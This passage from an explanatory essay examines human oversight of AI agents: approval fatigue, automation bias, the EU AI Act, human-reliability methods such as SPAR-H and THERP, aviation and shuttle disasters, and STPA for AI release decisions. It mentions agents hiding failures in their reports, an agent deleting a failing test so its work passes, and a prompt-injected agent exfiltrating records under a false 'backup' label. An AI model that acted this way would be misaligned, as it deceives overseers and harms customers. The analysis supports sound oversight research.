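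Some of Bainbridge's remedies carry over more easily. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Automatic systems should also fail in obvious ways, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to fix. AI agents can be worse in this respect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed their failures.

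*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in how people work purely as a risk, and argues that training, procedures and automation would all fail without people who adapt them to circumstances. In the bird task, for example, people raised the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90% by sometimes departing from its advice. Designers who consider only the pessimistic findings may overlook this and restrict people even further.

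### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. Theirs is a position paper, which means that it argues for a view and reports no new experiment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Overseeing an agent takes attention, awareness of what the agent is doing, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. Extended use of AI systems weakens these capacities.
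3. The people who oversee agents are largely the people who use them.
4. Overseeing agents therefore makes people worse at overseeing them.

The claim that the supervisor's job is demanding is well supported. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every sequence of steps in advance, so someone has to judge the actions while the agent is working. The agent's reasoning, plans and commands can arrive faster than anyone can read them. But a person need not make all of these judgements. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, whereas an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.

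Evidence that using AI weakens these capacities is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from several fields that link sustained use to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. They also cite a small study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. This doesn't prove that they lost an ability, because the model made the task easier. Developers also report that approving an agent's steps is stultifying or that they have to babysit its outputs. These reports may not be representative, since people who find the work interesting have less reason to write about it.

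Studies of experienced developers show that they take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. This is over-reliance, but developers who have lost no skill might do the same under a deadline. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but that decline might be temporary fatigue. To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to plant errors and compare how many the same people catch before and after several months of work with agents, with a comparison group that works without them.

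The idea that overseers are also users fits most developers, but not auditors who check other people's agents and rarely use one themselves. It also doesn't distinguish developers who read and question every change, and so practise the skills that oversight requires, from those who approve changes unread. The evidence so far better supports the claim that passive use weakens oversight than the broader claim that oversight weakens the overseer.

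Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread through training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce more confident summaries with fewer details, which would make the next review even harder to do well. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and cite research in which users preferred models that flattered them. Each link is plausible, but the research doesn't show that the complete loop is already operating.

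One of the objections the paper answers is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. They argue that training on human preferences can't provide these advances by itself, because the preferences would come from the same tired raters.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that this is partly true, but people rarely study explanations closely, explanations can themselves be wrong, and no interface can make up for excessively long sessions. The proposed remedies therefore also involve employers, who could rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and agents could present related changes together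 for a single review. Users may resist some of these measures, since there is early evidence that they like systems less when those systems discourage over-reliance.

A third objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Developers of agents can measure how users change with experience.

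### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which frequent requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for the approval rate, compared with the 97% that the company reported in August 2026. The agent may have got better at proposing acceptable actions, so this rise doesn't show that fatigue is growing.

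Many users stop reviewing requests. Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reproduction of Anthropic's report, notes that Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

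Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. This suggests that people adapt by watching the agent's work overall instead of approving each step. However, someone who has turned approvals off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so we should expect some increase. The figures also don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments, or whether cautious people gave up on the product before they reached 750 sessions.

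Other users keep the permission requests but exempt certain commands from them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that does this. Most of these rules allowed any script in a common language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that requires a person to approve every risky step may therefore have much less oversight than it thinks.

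In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, so many developers now supervise a checker as well as an agent. This again raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. In the company's experiment, the check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers had refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, well below their overall refusal rate. A person and the check together would therefore have caught barely more than the check alone. People might do better if they saw a few doubtful cases without dozens of routine requests in between. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

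### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This definition is broader than the psychological one because it covers any kind of over-reliance.

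The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police work, the setting of Green's example of automation bias.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law from July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that most of the technical standards for high-risk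 systems are still under development. Companies therefore don't know in detail which measures against automation bias will be sufficient.

Knowing that a system can be wrong may do little to prevent over-reliance on it. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that the model was sometimes wrong, and still became more confident in its wrong answers after researching them. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the Act, and argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it. For example, a provider can add a warning to the screen, but the employer decides how many cases an overseer must review in an hour.

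### Do oversight rules assume abilities that people lack?

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can provide this oversight, but most of the evidence suggests they can't. Second, as a result, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a human reassures the public. They also let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

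Green instead proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Green also describes a case where oversight worked better. Staff at a US child welfare agency used a tool that scored the risk to a child, and they were less likely to follow its scores when these were wrong. They had other information about the families, so they did not depend on the score alone. Like the bird experiment, this case suggests that people can be useful overseers when they have information that the system lacks, and that Green's criticism applies most strongly when they don't.

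Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and wants to design institutions that allow for this. Democracies limit officials' terms, make them give reasons and let courts review their decisions because they don't assume that officials are wise or honest. Laux would apply similar safeguards to the overseers of AI, such as having groups make decisions and separate reviewers check them afterwards. Laux also notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on automation bias and on the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms.

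Laux's reasons for keeping people involved include legitimacy, accountability and dignity, which don't depend on accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may be entitled to have a person answer for the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the algorithm. But that person must have considered the case, and an official who approves 97% of recommendations at a glance has not done so.

Green's demand for evidence is reasonable but can be hard to meet. If a system makes one serious error in 10,000 cases, a trial of 500 cases will probably contain none, and the agency will learn almost nothing about whether its staff would catch one. To test this, the agency would have to plant errors, which requires knowing in advance what a serious error looks like.

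## Estimating the probability of human error

Nuclear plant operators rarely face a serious accident, so there are too few cases to measure how often they mishandle one. Engineers still need that rate, because they estimate a plant's risk by multiplying the frequency of a fault by the probability that each safeguard fails, and some safeguards are people. Human reliability analysis therefore assigns each human step a human error probability, which is the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task under stated conditions.

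Suppose a cooling pump fails once in ten years, its backup fails to start one time in 100, and the operators must then open a valve by hand within 30 minutes. If the operators fail one time in ten, the plant will be damaged once in 10,000 years on average, but if they fail one time in two, it will be damaged once in 2,000 years. An AI company that counts on reviewers to stop dangerous actions also relies on an estimate of how often they will fail, even if no one has written it down.

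### From a nominal rate to a probability

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a method called SPAR-H to estimate the probability of human error. The analyst first asks whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting instruments to deciding to act, and has a nominal failure rate of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button, and has a nominal rate of 0.001. If a task involves both, the analyst calculates the two probabilities and adds them. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out. A developer can refuse a command proposed by an AI agent with one keystroke, so nearly all the risk of failure in that task comes from diagnosis.

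The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes such as communication and supervision. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for a neutral condition and higher for an unfavourable one. The analyst rates a condition as neutral unless they have enough information to judge it and think it significantly affects performance. Analysts also have to avoid counting one cause twice. A complex task takes longer, for example, so an analyst who has already penalised complexity shouldn't automatically penalise the resulting shortage of time.

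Suppose a reviewer has to diagnose a fault under high stress (a multiplier of 2), in a moderately complex situation (2), using a badly designed display (10). The combined multiplier is 40, and 0.01 × 40 = 0.40. Simple multiplication stops working in worse conditions, because a combined multiplier of 200 would give a probability of 2. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

probability = (N × M) / (N × (M − 1) + 1),

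where N is the nominal rate and M is the combined multiplier. In the example, this gives 0.40 / 1.39, or about 0.29. The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result can approach 1 but never exceed it. A multiplier of 200 gives 0.67.

The original SPAR-H worksheets from 2005 apply the correction whenever three or more conditions are unfavourable, which gives 0.29 here. Whaley and colleagues apply it only if the uncorrected result is above 1, which leaves the answer at 0.40. Two analysts who agree about every condition could therefore report different figures.

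SPAR-H also has a suggested minimum of 0.00001 for any single human error probability. Whaley and colleagues explain this with the rate of fatal heart attacks among men in their forties, which is about one in a million per hour. Someone who claims that an operator fails only once in a million attempts is ignoring the chance that the operator collapses. At such low probabilities, many other unlikely events that the analyst left out also matter.

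### When the second reviewer makes the same mistake

A company may try to reduce the risk of missed errors by having two people check an AI system's output. If each person misses 10% of the errors, and their mistakes are independent, 1% of the errors will get past both. But a reviewer may be more likely to miss an error that a colleague has already missed, which analysts call dependence.

The usual formulas come from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Guttmann and Swain set out in 1983 in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The formulas cover five levels of dependence. In the table below, k is the second reviewer's miss rate with no dependence, 10% in the example.

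| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k = 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 = 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 = 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 = 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors that the first one missed. If a third reviewer is equally dependent on the second, 3% of errors get through all three, compared with 0.1% if the reviewers are independent. Dependence matters more when reviewers are good. Two independent reviewers who each miss one error in 1,000 would both miss the same error one time in a million, but under high dependence they would both miss about one in 2,000.

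According to Whaley and colleagues, dependence between whole tasks arises when people keep the same mistaken picture of a situation. Missing or misleading feedback can cause this, and so can a situation's resemblance to a familiar one. They consider dependence likely if a second checker watches the first one work, knows and trusts that person, and doesn't have to fill in a form. But they warn analysts against assuming dependence merely because one task follows another, since new information can correct the mistake.

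Two reviewers of AI output can share a mistaken belief without communicating, for example if both read the same summary written by the agent. A company could make their errors less dependent on each other by giving the second reviewer the raw logs and hiding the first reviewer's verdict. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match separately, which removes one source of dependence, but both may still be misled by the same blurred photograph.

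The THERP formulas have a weak empirical basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five are versions of

a + (1 − a) × k,

where a, the degree of dependence, is 5% for low, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high dependence. Guttmann and Swain gave no documented basis for these values and recommended updating them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

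Yang and Park tried to estimate a from the errors of students operating a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they got values from 20% to 100%. Each value rests on only one or two cases in which a student failed at both actions, and they had to assume a value for k. Dependence seemed weaker when the two actions used different parts of the interface, which would support giving reviewers separate sources of information. Yang and Park call the results preliminary.

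The same formula gives a rough estimate of the dependence between the human testers and the automatic check in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The testers missed 86.4% of all the commands, but 94.8% of those that the check had missed. Solving 0.948 = a + (1 − a) × 0.864 for a, the degree of dependence, gives about 62%, slightly above THERP's high level. The true value could be quite different, because testers refused only six of the commands that the check missed. THERP also assumes that both checkers are people. Dependence could be estimated only because the company tried both safeguards on the same commands.

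### Comparing predictions with crews in a simulator

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes the first major comparison of human reliability predictions with the performance of real crews. Fourteen crews of professional operators responded to simulated accidents in a full-scale control room in Halden, Norway, without knowing what would happen. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, received detailed descriptions of the accidents and predicted how likely crews were to fail at each task. The researchers who evaluated the predictions saw the crews' results only after finishing their evaluation, and the staff who analysed the crews did not see the predictions.

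There were two kinds of accident, each with an easier and a harder version. In the first, a tube bursts in a steam generator, which transfers heat from the reactor's water to the water that makes steam for the turbines. The crew has to identify and isolate the leaking generator. In the second, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew has to cool the reactor directly by opening relief valves and pumping in water.

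| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking steam generator | Normal instruments | At most 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the leaking steam generator | Radiation readings missing, steam pipe also broken | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off a relief valve that is stuck partly open | Indicator shows "open" | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a relief valve that is stuck partly open | Indicator shows "closed" | 7 of 7 |
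| Start direct cooling before the generators run dry | Normal instruments | 0 of 10 |
| Start direct cooling before the generators run dry | Two of three water gauges wrong, one pump too weak | 7 of 10 |

Crews mostly failed when their instruments misled them. The relief valve comparison shows this most clearly, because the only planned difference was what the indicator showed. In the last case, the procedure required crews to start direct cooling once the water level in two generators fell below 12%. Two gauges were stuck just above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, which covers this study and a later American one, adds that some operators seemed to follow procedures word for word to cope with stress. An AI reviewer with a checklist could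 fail in the same way if the agent's report wrongly shows every item as passed.

The analysts' predictions varied widely. Even without the highest and lowest figures for each task, the predicted probabilities differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of water. Many analysts underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks. Some predicted similar failure rates for tasks that no crew failed and tasks that most crews failed. No method consistently overestimated risk, although regulators often assume that a particular method will and use it as a first filter.

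This study left unclear how much of the spread came from the methods and how much from the people using them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore had more than one team apply each method. Nine teams predicted how four crews would perform in an American plant's training simulator. The teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two tasks measured.

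*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams using the same method usually estimated error probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, and that most teams ranked the tasks correctly. All nine teams agreed on which task was easiest, but their error probabilities for it differed by a factor of about 1,000. Liao and colleagues think this shows that analysts have no agreed failure rate for good conditions.

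Much of the disagreement came from choices the methods leave open. Analysts had to decide which procedural steps to include in a time estimate, how to rate each condition and whether to assume a crew would catch its own mistakes. Some extended a method to conditions it didn't cover. Teams that studied the accidents in more detail tended to understand them better but did not necessarily estimate probabilities more accurately.

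### What zero failures can establish

The crews' true failure rates are also uncertain, especially for the easier tasks. If crews fail at a task 1% of the time, all 14 crews will succeed 87% of the time. If they fail only 0.1% of the time, all 14 will succeed 99% of the time. A perfect record therefore barely distinguishes between these two rates. Even at a failure rate of 10%, all 14 would succeed 23% of the time. The researchers calculated that for tasks with no failures, the upper end of the plausible range was about 1,000 times the lower end. The results clearly ruled out only failure rates above about 10%.

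A study would need about 300 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Few AI companies could run thousands of realistic emergencies with their own reviewers. The uncertainty is much smaller when people fail often, so even a modest trial can show that a safeguard is bad.

For this reason, the researchers relied more on observations of how crews struggled than on counts of failures. They also warn against treating the counts as accident rates, because they set stricter time limits than a normal risk analysis would. Some crews that missed a limit still completed the task later and brought the plant under control.

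All seven crews that failed to start direct cooling before the generators ran dry still started it in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Most analysts had expected the first failure to make a second one more likely, and those using THERP's approach predicted too many failures. If the chance of a second failure had been at least 50%, as high dependence implies, the chance of all seven crews succeeding would have been below 1%. The NRC concluded that analysts focus too much on fixed features, such as whether the same crew does both tasks, and too little on what the crew learns between the tasks.

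The NRC has since introduced a model of dependence that traces how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh's *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* still describes dependence as a critical source of uncertainty. For AI oversight, the simulator result suggests that a second review is more useful after new evidence arrives. Someone who reads the server logs an hour after a command has run may notice what two people missed beforehand, although by then the damage may be irreversible.

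### The pilot responses that Boeing assumed

Aircraft manufacturers also have to consider what people will do when equipment fails. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. This activated MCAS, software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches and the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

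The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. As NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains, Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake, and had rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements for a system are. Boeing's rating depended on several assumptions about pilots:

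- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the memorised procedure for this kind of failure, which includes switching off the electric trim.

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. Boeing also had pilots test the hazard in a simulator. The simulator moved the tail as MCAS would have, so the pilots saw a control wheel turning, felt the controls get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so these pilots had an easier problem to diagnose than those on the real flights. There, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake,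 which warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

None of the three crews whose flights the NTSB compared behaved as Boeing had assumed. The first crew flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its accident, with the same fault, and landed safely. They corrected several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew in the Lion Air accident countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes but didn't fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the electric trim while the aircraft was still badly out of balance. Flight data suggest that they later switched it back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

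A SPAR-H analyst who considered only the moving tail might have rated every condition as neutral and estimated a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis. An analyst who included all the alarms could have chosen the multipliers of 2, 2 and 10 from the earlier example and arrived at 29%. The comparison shows how much the result depends on which events the analyst includes, though neither figure estimates how often real pilots would fail.

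The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alarm that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already noted that no method was available to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB's findings were preliminary, and the accidents also had organisational causes, but even with better management, the simulator test would have been unrealistic without the missing alarms.

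### Human intervention in an AI safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer might argue in a safety case that a person will stop any dangerous action an agent attempts. To support this claim, the developer would have to test whether people do stop such actions under the conditions in which the agent is likely to fail.

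Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page, and an agent that reads the page tries to copy customer records to an outside server. A developer could show reviewers only the copying command and record how many refuse it. This would repeat Boeing's mistake if the attack also changed other things reviewers see. The agent might describe the transfer as a routine backup, or several security systems might raise different alarms at once. A realistic test would start with the malicious web page and show reviewers whatever the agent and the security systems produce in response.

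The test would also have to measure time. SPAR-H compares the time available with the time required, including the time people need to gather information and get permission. If the records take three minutes to copy and a reviewer needs four minutes to understand the request, a transfer already under way will finish before the reviewer can stop it. Test organisers should therefore define success as preventing the harm within a stated time, so that a reviewer who notices the problem but can't find the person authorised to disconnect the agent is counted as failing.

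If the safety case relies on several safeguards, the developer has to test them on the same failures. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a year, an automatic check misses 11, and the developer assumes that a human reviewer will catch 90% of those 11. About one dangerous action a year would then get through. Anthropic's automatic check also missed 11% of dangerous commands, but the human testers refused only about 5% of the commands it missed. At these rates, about ten dangerous actions a year would get through.

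Two studies from 2026 provide parts of such a test. Anthropic's experiment measured real refusals, but not how people would handle an attack that unfolds over many steps. Turan's simulation included the reviewer's workload, but used an assumed failure rate. A developer could combine the two approaches by measuring how reviewers' performance changes with workload and using the results in the simulation.

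Developers could also borrow the blind design of the Halden study. Before a trial, the people who wrote the safety case would record how often and in what ways they expect reviewers to fail. Someone else would run the trial without seeing these predictions. If the reviewers failed far more often than expected, the developer would have reason to doubt the safety case's other assumptions about people, including untested ones.

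### Do methods for control rooms suit AI oversight?

These methods seem poorly suited to AI oversight. Control-room operators hold licences, train on simulators and follow written procedures for accidents that engineers have foreseen. A developer who supervises a coding agent usually has no such procedure, and the agent may fail in a way that nobody has described. SPAR-H is little help here because analysts must identify the task at which people might fail before they can apply it. Training on human approval can also leave an AI system with mainly the faults that reviewers overlook, whereas pumps don't adapt to their operators.

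The nominal rates don't apply to AI oversight. To predict the 86% miss rate of Anthropic's testers from SPAR-H's nominal rate of 1%, an analyst would have had to find conditions that multiply the odds of failure by about 630. The basis for such adjustments is still under review even in nuclear power, where the NRC funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate how one of the NRC's newer methods adjusts error probabilities to conditions.

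These methods can still expose assumptions that a designer has overlooked. Whoever fills in a SPAR-H worksheet has to state how long the reviewer has, what the screen shows and what training the reviewer has received. Choosing a level of dependence requires asking whether the second reviewer sees anything the first did not. A designer who has only written "a human approves all high-risk actions" may not have considered any of this.

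The Halden study gives some support to using the methods in this way. Analysts who described in detail how a crew might fail often predicted what crews did, even when their probabilities were no better than anyone else's. For AI oversight, a similarly detailed account might describe a reviewer who reads the agent's summary, sees that all tests have passed and approves the change without noticing that the agent deleted the failing test. Developers can stage this situation to check whether reviewers miss the deletion, without first agreeing on a probability.

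Writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that anyone will question it. The FAA's guidance stated that "the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce the forces on the controls. Boeing relied on this assumption in its safety assessment, and the FAA approved the aircraft.

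## Why organisations come to accept rising risk

Before the 737 MAX crashes, some of the FAA's own engineers had raised concerns about the aircraft's certification. Their managers overruled them, according to a congressional investigation cited in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026). A human error probability doesn't explain why an organisation carries on after its own staff have pointed out a danger. Researchers have developed several theories to explain this, and have applied most of them to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

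### Three explanations of the Challenger disaster

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. NASA had known for years that O-rings sometimes came back eroded. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the rings might not seal in the cold, but managers at both organisations went ahead with the launch.

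The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed normal accident theory in 1984. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly from the last that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and contradictory readings led the operators to misunderstand the reactor's state.

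Challenger fits this theory only in part. A launch is very tightly coupled, since nobody can switch off a solid-fuel booster once it is burning. But the accident began with a single part that engineers were already worried about, so it didn't come from a surprising interaction between parts. Perrow later put more emphasis on the managers' power to overrule the engineers.

High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as the aircraft carriers and air traffic control that Karlene Roberts and others studied in the 1980s. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described what such organisations have in common. Their staff look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, keep track of front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. In one case, a seaman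 on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent the aircraft already in the air to land elsewhere, and publicly praised the seaman the next day. By this standard, NASA failed because it came to accept a small failure, and because rank counted for more than expertise on the evening before the launch.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the launch decision in detail and attributed it to the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a breach of safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Engineers found erosion that the design did not allow for, analysed it and classed it as an acceptable risk. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, so the next case of erosion had to be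 worse before it caused alarm. NASA had once had to prove that a launch was safe, but by 1986 people who wanted to delay one had to prove that it was unsafe.

Good procedures offer less protection in Vaughan's account than in the high-reliability one. NASA held formal reviews before every flight, where staff recorded and discussed the erosion. Most of the people involved followed the rules and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly.

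### Different advice for designers

Suppose a company's coding agents can change its software and deploy the changes within minutes. Someone who accepts Perrow's theory would make this system simpler and slower, for example by holding every change for a day, or would keep agents off the most important servers. A high-reliability theorist would let any employee halt the agents, thank those who do so even if the alarm is false, and investigate near misses. Vaughan's work suggests deciding in advance what agent behaviour is unacceptable, and requiring anyone who wants to relax that limit to bring new evidence to someone outside the team.

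A company could do all of this, but the theories conflict over redundancy. High-reliability theorists value overlapping checks, so they would probably welcome a second AI monitor. Perrow thought that extra safeguards add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. For instance, engineers might review code less carefully because they expect the monitor to catch any mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) sides with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that an added control can help if designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is best, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

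### A release decision as a control loop

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the people and machines that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, which can happen even if every part works as intended. In the Challenger case, the presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had at first recommended against launching. They had the authority to stop the launch but not the information that would have led them to do so.

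Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then map who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For every control action, they ask under what circumstances it would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act unsafely or a sound decision might have no effect.

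Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. One hazard in their analysis is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. The same hazard arises when a company releases a model. In a simple version of the release decision, a safety officer can approve, restrict or withdraw the model, and judges its abilities from test results, monitoring and incident reports. STPA covers four ways in which the officer's actions can be unsafe.

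| Type of unsafe action | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking a necessary action | Nobody restricts the model after users get around its safeguards | The officer can approve models but has no clear authority to restrict them |
| Taking a harmful action | The officer approves a model that is too capable for its safeguards | The tests used an earlier version |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | The officer withdraws the model after the damage is done | Incident reports wait in a queue |
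| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | A temporary approval stays in force for months | The approval has no end date |

Each row suggests a requirement. An approval could apply only to the version that was tested and expire on a set date. The company could also name someone with the authority to withdraw the model, and measure the time from the first report to the withdrawal. Carlucci and colleagues estimate from what companies have published that a person reviews an agent's session about 30 minutes after it finishes, which may be too late to prevent the damage.

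The officer's situation in this example resembles a gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in companies' published safety documents. The documents describe an executive who can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. They don't name anyone who can pause or restrict a model afterwards, or state what feedback either decision relies on. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have such a person without saying so publicly.

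Carlucci and colleagues used a second method, called FRAM, to ask how ordinary work could weaken initially sound controls. In their scenario, exceptions to permission rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each adjustment makes sense by itself, but all of them come from the same wish for speed and fewer false alarms, so several safeguards weaken at once. A new model can also suddenly make monitoring less effective, because staff set up the monitors for the old one.

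Nobody has shown that these scenarios occur in practice. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They expect that other analysts would find different hazards, and they do not rank their own by likelihood. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI systems more generally, but it mainly considers a simple loop and leaves several important cases for later, including multiple agents and systems that modify their own training. Neither paper tests whether companies that use STPA have fewer accidents. For now, the method is best used as a disciplined way to ask who can stop a model and how they would know that they should.

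### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations building advanced AI are prone to the same drift towards accepting more risk as NASA and Boeing, and that safety teams, model evaluations and published safety policies protect against it less than they appear to. A company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift, because the drift happens within that process. They describe four mechanisms of this drift.

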